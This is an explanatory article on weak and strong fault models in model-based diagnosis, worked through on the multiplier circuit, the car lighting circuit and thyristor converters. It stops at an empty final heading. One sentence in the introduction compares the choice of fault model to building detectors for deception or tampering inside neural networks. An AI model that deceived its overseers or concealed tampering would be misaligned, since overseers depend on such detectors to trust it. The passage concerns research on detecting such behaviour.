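# Weak fault models, strong fault models and detecting faults nobody anticipated

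## How a program diagnoses a device from a model

Model-based diagnosis is a branch of artificial intelligence for finding out why a device has stopped working. A diagnosis program uses a model that describes the device's components, how each one behaves and how they connect. The program compares the behavior the model predicts with the measured behavior, and uses the differences to work out which components could be faulty. Researchers developed the approach in the 1980s, mostly on digital circuits.

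Anyone who builds such a model must decide how much it should include about failure. A weak fault model describes only correct behavior and leaves a faulty component free to do anything. A strong fault model also describes how faulty components behave. The names refer to how tightly the model constrains a faulty component, and a weak model is not necessarily worse. The choice matters most when a device breaks in a way that nobody foresaw. Researchers who look for deception or tampering inside neural networks now face a similar choice, since they can fit a detector to a network's normal processing alone or train one on examples of the behavior they want to detect.

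### Before device models

Many earlier diagnostic programs matched symptoms against rules of thumb that their builders had collected from experts. The programs made little use of knowledge about how the patient or machine worked. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gives the medical program MYCIN as a notable example.

Struss (2008), in *Model-based Problem Solving*, uses a car to illustrate the trouble with diagnostic rules based on experience. One rule lists a flat battery among the possible causes when the engine does not start. Another rules out the battery if the lights are on. Both are sensible for a car with one battery. In a car with two, the lights can work while the battery that feeds the starter is dead, so the second rule gives the wrong answer. That rule depends on the car's wiring, but the wiring is not mentioned in it. Rules based on experience also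 cannot be written until enough failures have occurred. Struss remarks that nobody would accept a mechanic's advice to come back next year, once the workshop has seen more cars of the new model, and nobody wants to learn about failures in nuclear power plants by waiting for them to happen.

Other early programs did simulate faults, but only those on a list. De Kleer and Williams (1989), in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, object that such programs assume that every failure mode is known in advance. This is sometimes true, but no one can guarantee it, and when it is false the program returns wrong diagnoses.

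### The device in logical form

Reiter starts from the design of the device instead. The *components* are a finite list of parts. The *system description*, or SD, is a set of logical sentences that give the behavior of the components and the connections between them. The *observations*, or OBS, are further sentences that record what someone has measured. One predicate does most of the work: AB(c), which means "component c is abnormal". A typical sentence in a system description covers adders:

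ADDER(x) ∧ ¬AB(x) → out(x) = in1(x) + in2(x)

In words, if x is an adder and is not abnormal, its output is the sum of its two inputs. The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". The sentence does not constrain the output of an abnormal adder.

A program begins by assuming ¬AB(c) for every component. If those assumptions contradict the system description and the observations, at least one of them is false, and the program has to give some up until the contradiction goes away. A *diagnosis* is an assignment of normal or abnormal to every component that is consistent with the system description and the observations. If Δ is the set of components that the assignment makes abnormal, the condition is that the following sentences can all be true together:

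SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c not in Δ}

Since Δ fixes the whole assignment, it is usual to write a diagnosis as just the set of faulty components.

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) gives the example of a circuit in which an and-gate feeds one input of an or-gate, and the or-gate's other input is 1. The or-gate should output 1 whatever the and-gate does, but it outputs 0. Assuming that the or-gate is abnormal removes the contradiction, so {or-gate} is a diagnosis. Assuming that only the and-gate is abnormal does not remove it. Assuming that both are abnormal does, so {and-gate, or-gate} is also a diagnosis, though there is no reason to think the and-gate is faulty. A diagnosis is *minimal* if no proper subset of it is also a diagnosis, and {or-gate} is the only minimal diagnosis here.

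Reiter required a diagnosis to be minimal, on a principle of parsimony, so his "diagnosis" is what later authors call a minimal diagnosis. *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1990) introduced the broader sense, in which a diagnosis need not be minimal, and Bertossi still uses it.

### Three multipliers and two adders

The standard example in this literature is a circuit with five components. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, used it to explain their General Diagnostic Engine, a program that can handle several simultaneous faults. The wiring is as follows:

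- M1 multiplies A by C to give X.
- M2 multiplies B by D to give Y.
- M3 multiplies C by E to give Z.
- The adder A1 adds X and Y to give F.
- The adder A2 adds Y and Z to give G.

The inputs are A=3, B=2, C=2, D=3 and E=3. Every multiplier should produce 6, so both outputs should be 12. Someone measures F=10 and G=12, but has not measured X, Y or Z.

The program starts with the wrong output, F. The prediction F=12 depends on M1 and M2 each producing 6 and on A1 adding them correctly. The observed value is 10, so M1, M2 and A1 cannot all be normal. A set of assumptions about components that cannot all hold given the observations is called a *conflict*, and this one is written {A1, M1, M2}.

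A second conflict is easier to miss because it involves G, which has the value it should have. Suppose M1 and A1 are normal. Then X is 6, and since F is 10, Y must be 4. If M3 and A2 are also normal, Z is 6 and G should be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is also a conflict. M2 is not in it because we inferred Y from F instead of multiplying B by D. A correct reading at one output can therefore be evidence of a fault when another output is wrong.

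Any set that contains a conflict is also a conflict, so a program needs to keep only the minimal ones. This circuit has just these two. Both are *positive* conflicts, meaning that at least one component in each is faulty. Other kinds of conflicts, which rule out combinations of faults, can appear once a model describes faulty behavior.

Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the smallest sets that share at least one component with every conflict. De Kleer and Williams build them up one conflict at a time. Before any measurement the only minimal diagnosis is the empty set, meaning that everything works. The conflict {A1, M1, M2} rules that out and leaves {A1}, {M1} and {M2}. Of these, {A1} and {M1} also share a member with {A1, A2, M1, M3}, so they stand. {M2} does not, and the program has to extend it with one member of the second conflict. Adding A1 or M1 is pointless, since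 each is already a diagnosis alone. Adding A2 or M3 gives something new. That leaves four minimal diagnoses, and arithmetic gives what each one requires of the faulty parts:

| Minimal diagnosis | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| {A1} | A1 added 6 and 6 and got 10 |
| {M1} | M1 multiplied 3 by 2 and got 4 |
| {M2, M3} | M2 produced 4 instead of 6, and M3 produced 8 instead of 6 |
| {A2, M2} | M2 produced 4 instead of 6, and A2 added 4 and 6 and got 12 |

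The last two seem contrived because each requires a second error that happens to cancel the first at G. Most repairers would set them aside, and de Kleer and Williams regard {A1} and {M1} as much more probable. But logic alone cannot rule them out. Earlier programs often avoided the problem by assuming that only one component had failed. The failed component must then belong to every conflict, and the two conflicts share only A1 and M1. *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting* (Hamscher and Davis, 1987) works through the same circuit under that assumption.

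The minimal diagnoses represent a much larger set of diagnoses. Each of the five components can be normal or abnormal, which gives 32 possible assignments. The measurement F=10 rules out the four in which A1, M1 and M2 are all normal. Adding G=12 rules out one more, in which only M2 is abnormal. The remaining 27 assignments are all diagnoses, including the one in which all five components are abnormal.

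### Detecting, locating and identifying a fault

Struss separates three tasks that are often all called "diagnosis". Fault detection means finding that something is wrong, fault localization means finding which component is faulty, and fault identification means finding what is wrong with that component.

To detect a fault, a program needs only a model of the working device and a measurement that contradicts it. In the circuit, F=10 is such a measurement. The program can also miss a fault because nobody measured in the right place. If G=12 had been the only reading, it would not have detected the fault.

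Localization has produced four minimal diagnoses, and narrowing them down takes another measurement. De Kleer and Williams recommend measuring X, the only point that can separate the two most likely diagnoses. If X is 4, M1 has multiplied wrongly, and {M1} is the only minimal diagnosis left. If X is 6, {M1} is no longer a diagnosis and the other three remain. M1 could still be broken in a way that multiplying 3 by 2 does not reveal, because De Kleer and Williams do not assume that a faulty component misbehaves on every input.

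Identifying a fault, unlike locating it, requires knowledge of how parts fail. Suppose X is 4 instead of 6. In binary, 6 is 110 and 4 is 100, so one possible explanation is that the middle digit of M1's output is stuck at 0. A program could propose this only if its model included that kind of failure. A workshop that replaces whole parts can stop at localization, as Struss points out, but a diagnosis system on board a moving car has to tell dangerous faults from harmless ones to react properly.

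### Weak and strong models of one inverter

The inverter, the simplest of logic gates, turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. A weak fault model of it needs one sentence:

INVERTER(x) ∧ ¬AB(x) → (out(x) = 1 if and only if in(x) = 0)

Under this model, an abnormal inverter may output anything. *Approximate Model-Based Diagnosis Using Greedy Stochastic Search* (Feldman, Provan and van Gemund, 2014) defines weak fault models as those in which each component has one sentence of the form "if healthy, then this behavior" and the health of components appears nowhere else. This property is also called "ignorance of abnormal behavior".

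A strong fault model keeps that sentence and adds more. Two common failures of a logic gate are an output that stays at 0 whatever the input ("stuck at 0") and one that stays at 1 ("stuck at 1"):

INVERTER(x) ∧ AB(x) → S0(x) ∨ S1(x)

S0(x) → out(x) = 0

S1(x) → out(x) = 1

The sign ∨ means "or". The stuck-at sentences come from de Kleer and Williams's 1989 paper. The first sentence, which limits an abnormal inverter to the listed faults, follows a form that Reiter offered for cases where the modeler knows every way a component can fail. A modeler may leave this sentence out, and then an abnormal inverter need not be stuck at anything.

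Suppose an inverter receives 0 and outputs 0. With either model, the program concludes that the inverter is abnormal. With the weak model, it cannot identify the fault or predict the output for an input of 1. With the strong model, only "stuck at 0" fits, so the program identifies that as the fault and predicts another 0, though this may be wrong if the actual fault is not on the model's list.

The minimal diagnoses summarize all the diagnoses under a weak model, but not always under a strong one. Under a weak model, adding faulty components to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis, because a faulty component can do whatever the observations require. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a subtractor with seven gates, where one set of readings leaves 96 diagnoses out of 128 possible assignments. Under a strong model, adding a faulty component can produce an assignment that is not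 a diagnosis. In their strong version of the subtractor, a faulty or-gate is stuck at 1 and a faulty and-gate is stuck at 0. For one set of readings, a faulty or-gate is a diagnosis by itself, because it sends a wrong 1 through an and-gate to the output. If that and-gate is also faulty, its output is 0, which contradicts the readings, so the two gates together are not a diagnosis.

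## The case for modeling only correct behavior

Several researchers in the 1980s concluded that a diagnosis program needs only a description of correct behavior. This view underlies de Kleer and Williams's General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), Reiter's theory of diagnosis and Randall Davis's programs at MIT. Davis and Hamscher's *Model-Based Reasoning* starts from the remark that knowing how something should work helps in finding out why it has stopped working.

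A manufacturer's specification describes how a working component behaves. If observations contradict that description, the component is not working. This inference doesn't use a description of the failure, so it holds equally well for failures that nobody has seen before. De Kleer and Williams put this view most forcefully in their 1989 paper, where they write that unforeseen failures "pose no difficulty" for a program that models only correct behavior, though they then go on to argue for adding fault models.

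In practice, observations usually contradict the combined specifications of several components rather than the specification of one, and most of the work in GDE goes into identifying those components.

### How GDE tracks its assumptions

GDE calculates a value for each point in a circuit and labels it with the components that must be normal for the value to be right. In the circuit of three multipliers and two adders, X=6 has the label {M1}, because it depends only on M1 multiplying 3 by 2 correctly. The prediction F=12 has the label {A1, M1, M2}. Inputs and measurements have an empty label, since they don't depend on any component.

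When someone measures F=10, the reading contradicts the predicted value, F=12. GDE merges the labels of the two values to get the first conflict, {A1, M1, M2}. It also works backwards from the new reading. If A1 and M2 are normal, X must be 10 − 6 = 4, so X gets a second value, 4, with the label {A1, M2}. The program can do this because the model of an adder is an equation among three numbers, which it can solve for any of them, even though a real adder cannot run in reverse. In the same way, Y gets the value 4 with the label {A1, M1}, which leads to the second conflict, {A1, A2, M1, M3}, by the calculation described earlier.

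After both measurements, de Kleer and Williams list these values for the three points that nobody has measured:

| Point | Value | Components that must be normal |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | M1 |
| X | 4 | A1 and M2, or A1, A2 and M3 |
| Y | 6 | M2, or A2 and M3 |
| Y | 4 | A1 and M1 |
| Z | 6 | M3, or A2 and M2 |
| Z | 8 | A1, A2 and M1 |

Each point has two incompatible values, but merging their labels gives only the two conflicts already found or larger sets that contain one of them. GDE avoids most of these larger sets because it works from the smallest labels upward and stops calculating under any set of assumptions that has already led to a contradiction.

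The program then builds minimal diagnoses from the conflicts as described earlier. De Kleer and Williams also work out the case where X is 5 rather than 4 or 6. In binary, 6 is 110 and 5 is 101, so no single stuck digit in M1's output would explain the reading. GDE can continue without such an explanation. The reading contradicts every value in the table for X, so each label for those values becomes a conflict: {M1}, {A1, M2} and {A1, A2, M3}. M1 must therefore be faulty, but it cannot be the only fault. The minimal diagnoses are {A1, M1}, {M1, M2, M3} and {A2, M1, M2}.

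GDE can also tolerate gaps in its reasoning. If it fails to calculate some value, it may miss a conflict and keep a diagnosis it should have dropped, but it will never drop a correct one for that reason.

### The one-way axiom

All of this depends on the direction of one arrow. For every component x, the model has an axiom of this form:

¬AB(x) → x behaves correctly

If a component behaves incorrectly, it is abnormal, but nothing follows if it behaves correctly, because an abnormal component may still give the right output. De Kleer and Williams give the example of an inverter whose output is stuck at 1, which is correct when its input is 0. GDE therefore infers nothing when two calculations of the same value agree.

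Replacing the arrow with "if and only if" adds the claim that a component is normal whenever it behaves correctly, so an abnormal component must be giving a wrong output at this moment. De Kleer and colleagues attribute this version to Olivier Raiman's program TRIAL and show its effect on two inverters in a row. The first inverter receives 0 and the second outputs 0, as they should if both work. Under the one-way axiom, all four assignments of normal and abnormal are diagnoses. Under the two-way axiom, the inverters must be either both normal or both abnormal, because the final output would be 1 if exactly one inverter gave a wrong output. Proving either inverter normal therefore proves the other normal too.

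The two-way axiom has a similar effect on the multiplier circuit. G depends on M2, M3 and A2. If exactly one of these gave a wrong output, G could not be 12. This rules out nine of the 27 assignments that the one-way axiom allows, leaving 18. The four minimal diagnoses stay the same.

These extra conclusions are sound only if "abnormal" means "misbehaving on the current inputs". A repairer usually wants to know whether a part is broken, and the stuck inverter is broken even when its output happens to be right. GDE uses the one-way axiom to allow for such parts.

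### When every larger set is also a diagnosis

De Kleer and colleagues state the one-way condition exactly. First, rewrite every sentence in the system description and the observations as a clause, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or". The sentence "if P then Q" becomes "not P, or Q". The axiom for an adder turns into:

¬ADDER(x) ∨ AB(x) ∨ out(x) = in1(x) + in2(x)

AB appears here without a negation sign. A system satisfies the *ignorance of abnormal behavior* condition if AB is never negated in its clauses. The strong model of the inverter does not, because the sentence limiting an abnormal inverter to two faults becomes the clause ¬INVERTER(x) ∨ ¬AB(x) ∨ S0(x) ∨ S1(x).

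This condition guarantees the property of weak fault models mentioned earlier, that adding faulty components to a diagnosis gives another diagnosis. Every diagnosis has values for all the points in the circuit that fit it. If one component changes from normal to abnormal and these values stay the same, the only change is that AB becomes true for that component. Every clause that was true stays true, because AB appears in the clauses only as an alternative that would make them true.

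The condition is sufficient for this property, but it is not necessary. De Kleer and colleagues found an exact criterion in the conflicts instead. They write the conflict {A1, M1, M2} as a clause:

AB(A1) ∨ AB(M1) ∨ AB(M2)

A conflict is positive if none of its terms has a negation sign. Any other conflict has at least one negated term, such as ¬AB(M2), which means that M2 is normal. Under the two-way axiom, for example, the multiplier circuit has the conflict AB(A2) ∨ ¬AB(M2) ∨ AB(M3), which means that if M2 is abnormal, then A2 or M3 is abnormal too.

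Their theorem is that the following two statements are equivalent:

1. Every set of components that contains a minimal diagnosis is itself a diagnosis.
2. All minimal conflicts are positive.

The proof uses the fact that an assignment is a diagnosis exactly when it makes every minimal conflict true.

The second statement implies the first. If all minimal conflicts are positive, a minimal diagnosis must contain at least one component from each conflict to make it true. Any superset also contains those components, so it makes the same conflicts true and is a diagnosis.

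For the other direction, suppose that every set containing a diagnosis is also a diagnosis. Take a conflict with some negated terms, and let P be the components in its unnegated terms and N those in its negated terms. The conflict means that the components in P cannot all be normal while those in N are all abnormal. We need to show that the unnegated terms alone form a conflict, since the original conflict is then not minimal.

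A conflict with negated terms rules out the components in P all being normal while those in N are all abnormal. If its unnegated terms, the ones for P, were not a conflict by themselves, all the components in P could be normal together. We could then assume that other components are normal too, one at a time, until no more could be added without a contradiction. The remaining components would form a minimal diagnosis that contains nothing from P. By assumption, any set containing a diagnosis is also a diagnosis, so the set of all components outside P would be one. In that diagnosis, everything in P would be normal and everything in N abnormal, which the conflict rules out. So the unnegated terms must be a conflict by themselves, and no minimal conflict can have a negated term.

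De Kleer and colleagues knew of no simple test on a model's sentences that identifies exactly the systems with only positive conflicts. In practice, people who wanted this property wrote models that satisfy the stricter condition.

### Proving faults but never health

Both minimal conflicts in the multiplier circuit are positive, so its 27 diagnoses are exactly the sets of components that contain at least one of the four minimal diagnoses. The readings at F and G excluded only five of the 32 possibilities, including the possibility that nothing is wrong.

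The theorem also implies that if all minimal conflicts are positive, the set of all components is a diagnosis whenever the model fits the observations. So every component is faulty in at least one diagnosis, and GDE can never *exonerate* a component, meaning prove that it is working, whatever measurements are taken. It can still prove that a component is faulty if the component belongs to every minimal diagnosis.

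De Kleer and Williams tested their program on the multiplier circuit with two unusual faults. M2 produced a result that was 2 too low and A2 produced one that was 2 too high, so the errors canceled at G. The program had no description of either fault, and each component's probability of failure was set at 0.01. After five successive readings (F=10, G=12, X=6, Y=4 and Z=6), M2 and A2 belonged to every remaining diagnosis, and the diagnosis that only these two were faulty had a probability of 0.970.

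Seven other diagnoses remain, because A1, M1 and M3 might each be faulty as well. GDE has readings for the inputs and outputs of all three, and each output is correct for its inputs. A1 added 6 and 4 and got 10, and M1 and M3 each multiplied 3 by 2 and got 6. Even so, the probability that each has failed is still the initial 0.01.

Davis's program does clear one component of this circuit, M2, but only by assuming that a single component is faulty. His method, *constraint suspension*, removes the equation for one suspect and checks whether the equations for all the other components fit the readings. Hamscher and Davis apply it to M2. Without M2's equation, M1 and A1 require Y to be 4, while M3 and A2 require it to be 6. No output from M2 can satisfy both, so the program drops M2 as a suspect. This rules out every possible misbehavior of M2 in one step, without anyone having to list them. But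 it shows only that M2 is not the sole fault. If M3 may be faulty too, Y can be 4, and M2 is a suspect again.

### Practical advantages

A model of correct behavior is comparatively easy to obtain and reuse. An engineer can write it from the specification before any unit has failed. Struss describes libraries that hold one model for each type of component, separate from the wiring of any device. To diagnose a car with two batteries, the program would use the same battery model twice with a different wiring diagram, whereas the diagnostic rules that fail on such a car would need rewriting.

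Lists of faults are harder to compile because, as Hamscher and Davis point out, the number of ways a component can fail grows quickly with its physical complexity. They mention a program for analog circuits that assumes a part can fail only through a short circuit or a break between its terminals. This works well for resistors and diodes, which have two terminals, but becomes unwieldy for parts with more.

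The difference is larger when faults occur together. A program that matches symptoms to known faults needs a record of the symptoms of each combination, and few people will have seen M2 and A2 fail together in the way de Kleer and Williams arranged. GDE handles two faults the same way as one.

These advantages depend on having a model, and Stern and Juba note in *Safe Partial Diagnosis from Normal Observations* that one is often very hard to obtain. They study theoretically how a program could learn a partial model by observing a system while it works normally, and how many observations it would need to find the faulty components in most cases.

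A program without a list of faults still makes assumptions about failure, for example that the wiring matches the diagram. In *Diagnosis Based on Description of Structure and Function*, Davis (1982) called reasoning from violated expectations a fundamental advance over traditional test generation. But he also found that it misses some well-known classes of faults, because it contains a hidden fault model that can't be separated from the method. He wanted such assumptions to be explicit, so that a program could withdraw them. *Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior* (Davis, 1984) describes a strategy in which the program starts with restrictive assumptions and relaxes them step by step to cover a broader range of faults.

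### The bulb that glows without power

The main complaint about GDE comes from its creators, de Kleer and Williams. In their 1987 paper they assumed that a faulty component's outputs are random and carry no information. Two years later they pointed out that, under this assumption, GDE treats a light bulb as equally likely to burn out or to stay lit forever, even when disconnected.

Struss shows the effect on a car. A battery feeds the starter, the rear lights and the headlights through six wires. The starter does not work, the rear lights are dark and the headlights are lit. A driver would conclude that the starter and the rear lights are broken, and this is one of 22 minimal diagnoses. Another is that the battery and the headlights are broken. The dead battery would explain the starter and the rear lights, and the broken headlights would be lit without power.

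Defenders of the approach can reply that an odd diagnosis is sometimes the true one. Another of the 21 diagnoses is that two wires are faulty, one near the battery and one leading to the headlights. Struss explains that this could happen if both wires were broken but the loose end on the headlight side was touching a live conductor. A program whose fault models leave out this kind of short circuit might reject the correct diagnosis, while GDE would keep it.

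They can also reply that more measurements will remove most of the odd diagnoses. Suppose someone finds normal voltage at the battery's terminals. The starter should then be turning, unless the starter or one of the two wires leading to it is broken. The diagnosis that the battery and headlights are both broken no longer explains the readings, so the program drops it without needing a model of how bulbs fail.

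Before that measurement, however, GDE gives little preference to the driver's diagnosis. It ranks diagnoses by how often each component fails, but both of these involve two faults, so they are about equally probable unless batteries and headlights fail much less often than starters and rear lights. To choose between them, the program would need to include the fact that a broken headlight is dark.

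## The case for listing every way a component can fail

Struss and Dressler (1989), in *"Physical Negation": Integrating Fault Models into the General Diagnostic Engine*, extended GDE to use knowledge of how components fail and named the result GDE+. Like GDE, it tests the assumption that a component works, but it also tests the assumption that the component is faulty by checking whether any known fault fits the observations. If none does, GDE+ infers that the component works.

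### From "not working" to a list of faults

Struss and Dressler thought that physical parts cannot fail in just any way. A part that stops doing its job starts to behave in one of several unintended ways, and an engineer can describe those too. Their *physical negation* axiom adds this claim to the system description. For a component c with fault modes F1 to Fn, it reads:

AB(c) → F1(c) ∨ F2(c) ∨ … ∨ Fn(c)

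Each fault mode has its own behavior model, as the inverter's "stuck at 0" mode did. The axiom has the form Reiter proposed for modelers who know every way a component can fail. Struss and Dressler made it work in GDE, using an extended version of the bookkeeping that attaches labels to values.

The lists of faults can be short. Iwanowski's lecture slides, *Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, give examples for a simple lighting circuit. A wire can be broken, shorted to ground, shorted to the supply voltage or corroded. A lamp can be blown, corroded, loosely connected or missing from its socket. The slides list six faults for the battery, four of which are gaps or loose contacts at its terminals.

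The axiom allows GDE+ to exonerate components, which GDE could never do. Suppose the program has made some assumptions about other components, and call them MA, for "mode assignment". If MA and F1(c) together contradict the system description and the observations, then c does not have fault F1 as long as MA holds. Suppose the program finds such a contradiction for every fault on the list. An abnormal c would need to have one of those faults, so c must be normal:

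If SD ∪ OBS ∪ {MA, Fi(c)} is contradictory for every i, then SD ∪ OBS ∪ {MA} implies ¬AB(c).

If MA is empty, the component is cleared whatever the state of the others. This reasoning by elimination gives the right answer only if the list of fault modes is complete.

### Where the car's 22 diagnoses come from

In Struss's car example, the starter does not work, the rear lights are dark and the headlights are lit. Wire1 and Wire2 connect the battery to the starter, Wire3 and Wire4 continue to the rear lights, and Wire5 and Wire6 continue from there to the headlights. Using only models of correct behavior, Struss finds four minimal conflicts.

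Two of them come from reasoning forward from the battery. If the battery, Wire1, Wire2 and the starter all worked, the starter would turn. If the battery, the first four wires and the rear lights all worked, the rear lights would be lit. Each prediction is false, so each of these sets is a conflict:

1. {Battery, Wire1, Wire2, Starter}
2. {Battery, Wire1, Wire2, Wire3, Wire4, RLight}

The other two come from reasoning backward from the headlights. If the headlights work and are lit, there must be a voltage across them. Good wires would carry that voltage back to the rear lights, which should then be lit, and further back to the starter, which should then turn:

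3. {HLight, Wire5, Wire6, RLight}
4. {HLight, Wire5, Wire6, Wire3, Wire4, Starter}

A program that can reason only from causes to effects misses the last two. Iwanowski shows this on a similar circuit with three lamps in parallel, one of them lit. Such a program accepts a dead battery as the whole diagnosis because it never calculates any voltages, so it finds no conflict between the dead battery and the lit lamp.

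A minimal diagnosis has to share a component with each of the four conflicts. The battery, Wire1 and Wire2 always appear in the conflicts together, so they are interchangeable here, and so are the headlights, Wire5 and Wire6. Wire3 and Wire4 form another such pair. That leaves four kinds of minimal diagnosis:

| Faulty components | Number of diagnoses |
|---|---|
| The starter and the rear lights | 1 |
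| One of battery, Wire1, Wire2, and one of headlights, Wire5, Wire6 | 9 |
| The starter, one of Wire3, Wire4, and one of headlights, Wire5, Wire6 | 6 |
| The rear lights, one of Wire3, Wire4, and one of battery, Wire1, Wire2 | 6 |

The second row includes {Battery, HLight}, the diagnosis in which the battery is dead and the broken headlights are lit. These 22 are only the minimal diagnoses. All four conflicts are positive, so every larger set that contains one of the 22 is also a diagnosis. In total, 886 of the 1,024 possible assignments of normal and abnormal to the ten components are diagnoses.

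### What the fault models remove

Struss then adds the physical negation axiom and fault models, such as the rule that broken lights are never lit. Suppose the other fault models are equally simple: a broken wire carries no current, a dead battery supplies no voltage and a broken starter does not turn.

GDE+ can rule out faults in the headlights because their only listed fault is "broken", a broken light is dark, and these lights are lit. This shrinks Conflict 3 to {Wire5, Wire6, RLight}. In this wiring, power can reach the headlights only from the battery and through all six wires. A dead battery or a break in any wire would leave them dark, so GDE+ rules out faults in the battery and wires as well.

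Conflict 1 now contains only the starter, and conflict 2 only the rear lights. Both must be faulty, as the driver thought. This leaves one of the 886 diagnoses, without another measurement.

Struss (1991), in *A Theory of Model Simplification and Abstraction for Diagnosis*, describes an industrial use of THYC, a version of GDE+ for finding faults in electrical converters built from thyristors. A thyristor is a semiconductor switch that begins to conduct when it receives a pulse at its gate. With only a model of the working switch, the program could not rule out any component without extensive measurements, although a human expert could pick out the faulty thyristor without them. Struss then added models of two faults. A "punctured" thyristor acts like a plain wire, and a "blocking" one acts like an open switch. If neither model fitted the observations, THYC classed the thyristor as working.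 This worked well for a class of common devices and failures.

### Two inverters and kernel diagnoses

Listing every possible fault also affects how a program stores its diagnoses. De Kleer and colleagues show this with two inverters in series, I1 and I2. The input is 0, so the final output should be 0, but it is 1. If the model describes only correct behavior, there are three diagnoses: only I1 is faulty, only I2 is faulty, or both are.

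Suppose these inverters can fail in only two ways, with the output either stuck at 0 or shorted to the input, so that it copies the input. Then the two inverters cannot both be faulty, although each alone is still a diagnosis. I2 outputs 1, so if it is faulty, it must be shorted and its input must also be 1. But I1 has an input of 0, so it would output 0 if it were faulty in either way.

If I1 is faulty then I2 works, and vice versa, but the program cannot tell which one is faulty until someone measures the point between the two inverters. A 0 there would mean that I1 is faulty, but would not show which fault it has, since both faults turn a 0 into a 0. A second test with an input of 1 would distinguish them, because a stuck inverter would output 0 and a shorted one would output 1.

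The fault models add the conflict ¬AB(I1) ∨ ¬AB(I2), which means that at least one inverter is normal. Because this conflict is not positive, the minimal diagnoses no longer determine all the others. They are still {I1} and {I2}, as under the weak model, but they don't show that {I1, I2} is no longer a diagnosis.

De Kleer and colleagues propose a different summary. A *partial diagnosis* fixes the status of some components and leaves the others open, with the condition that every way of filling in the open ones gives a diagnosis. A *kernel diagnosis* is a partial diagnosis that would lose this property if any component were left out of it. Every diagnosis is an extension of at least one kernel diagnosis. Under the weak model the kernel diagnoses are AB(I1) and AB(I2), and each leaves the other inverter open. Under the strong model they are:

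AB(I1) ∧ ¬AB(I2)

¬AB(I1) ∧ AB(I2)

One can calculate them by multiplying out the minimal conflicts, as in ordinary algebra. Here the conflicts are AB(I1) ∨ AB(I2) and ¬AB(I1) ∨ ¬AB(I2). Taking one term from each gives four combinations, two of which drop out because they make the same inverter both normal and abnormal. In larger cases, one also deletes any combination that contains all the terms of another plus extra ones.

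If all minimal conflicts are positive, the kernel diagnoses match the minimal diagnoses one to one. By contrast, the car with its fault models has one kernel diagnosis, which has to name all ten components because changing the status of any of them produces a contradiction.

Struss doubts that kernel diagnoses are much use in practice. He imagines 17 components in a row, each of which should pass on a number unchanged but adds or subtracts 1 if it is faulty. The input is 0 and the output is 1. The 17 diagnoses with a single fault are the ones worth a repairer's time. But any odd number of faults can produce an output of 1, and changing one component's status always makes the number of faults even. No diagnosis can therefore leave a component's status unspecified, so each of the 65,536 diagnoses is a separate kernel diagnosis.

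Fault models also give the program more to check. With Iwanowski's lists, a battery has seven modes, including the correct one, and each wire or lamp has five. A circuit with one battery, six wires and three lamps then has more than 13 million possible mode assignments, compared with 1,024 when each part is just normal or abnormal. According to de Kleer and Williams, Struss limited the work by using fault modes only when the reasoning required them.

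### A fault that is not on the list

Physical negation can give the wrong answer in the case of the two broken wires, where one loose end touches a live conductor. Wire1 is the wire broken near the battery and Wire5 is the one with the live end, so the true diagnosis is {Wire1, Wire5}. The driver sees the same thing as before.

If "broken" is the only fault listed for a wire, GDE+ goes through the same steps as before. It concludes that both faulty wires are working and that the starter and the rear lights have failed. Nothing in the observations contradicts this. A repairer who trusted the program would replace two good parts without fixing the car.

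A modeler who had thought of this fault could add it to the list, and Iwanowski's list for wires does include a short to the supply voltage. The true diagnosis would then remain possible, but the lit headlights would no longer prove that Wire5 is sound. Each unusual fault that a modeler adds makes it a little harder to show that a component is sound, even in cars where the wiring is fine.

The thyristors had the same problem. Some switch on without a pulse at the gate if the voltage across them gets too high, and a damaged one may do so at a lower voltage than it should. Neither "punctured" nor "blocking" describes this behavior. Heat or a voltage that changes too fast can also trigger a thyristor.

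By 1991 Struss regarded this as a limit in principle. Observations can refute the claim that a component is in a certain mode, but they cannot confirm it, because the next observation might not fit. So we can establish that a component works only by ruling out every possible fault. That requires a complete list of the component's possible conditions, and he held that nobody can write one because nobody can anticipate every fault. On this view, any program that concludes that a component works assumes, at least implicitly, that its list is complete. The physical negation axiom makes this assumption explicit.

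### Why Struss rejected an unknown mode

One remedy is to end every list with "some other fault", an entry with no behavior model. De Kleer and Williams did this in their program Sherlock, and they report that Struss argued against it. Struss later explained that he objected because nothing can contradict a mode that makes no predictions. Exonerating a component requires contradicting every fault on its list, so a single unknown mode prevents it. In the car, headlights with an unknown fault might glow without power, so all 22 minimal diagnoses would return. The other fault models would then have no effect on the set of suspect components.

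De Kleer and colleagues agree that if the modeler doesn't know all the faulty behaviors, nothing useful follows from a component being abnormal, so there is little point in having fault modes. They suggest solving this with probabilities, which let a program keep the unknown mode and treat it as very unlikely.

De Kleer and Williams mention that Struss also argued against probabilities, but they don't give his reasons. This objection supports his objection to unknown faults. Without probabilities or some other ranking, an unknown fault counts as much as a burned-out bulb, so adding one to every list would undo what GDE+ had gained. His 2008 chapter, however, treats rankings and unknown modes as workable options.

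In 1991 he responded by letting the program withdraw the assumption that a list is complete. The framework, called DP for "Diagnosis as a Process", treats such assumptions as working hypotheses. A diagnosis then consists of a set of faulty components and a set of hypotheses that the program has withdrawn.

Struss applies this process to a thyristor. The program starts with the simple model of a working switch, and the observations contradict it, so the thyristor counts as faulty. It then tries the faults "punctured" and "blocking", and the observations contradict those too. The thyristor must be in some mode, so the program drops the simplifying assumption that high voltage alone never switches a thyristor on. It replaces the simple model of a working thyristor with a more detailed one and adds a new fault, a lowered switching voltage. If the observations contradict the new fault but fit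 the detailed model, the thyristor was working all along.

The program revises its assumptions only when it runs out of explanations. In the car with the shorted wire, it has an explanation that fits every observation, so it keeps its list of failure modes. A voltmeter at the starter would show no voltage because Wire1 is broken, but the program has concluded that the battery and all the wires are working. Because "broken" is the only failure listed for wires, no assignment of modes would fit that reading, and the program would have to revise its assumptions about what can happen to a wire.

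## The case for stating only what is physically impossible

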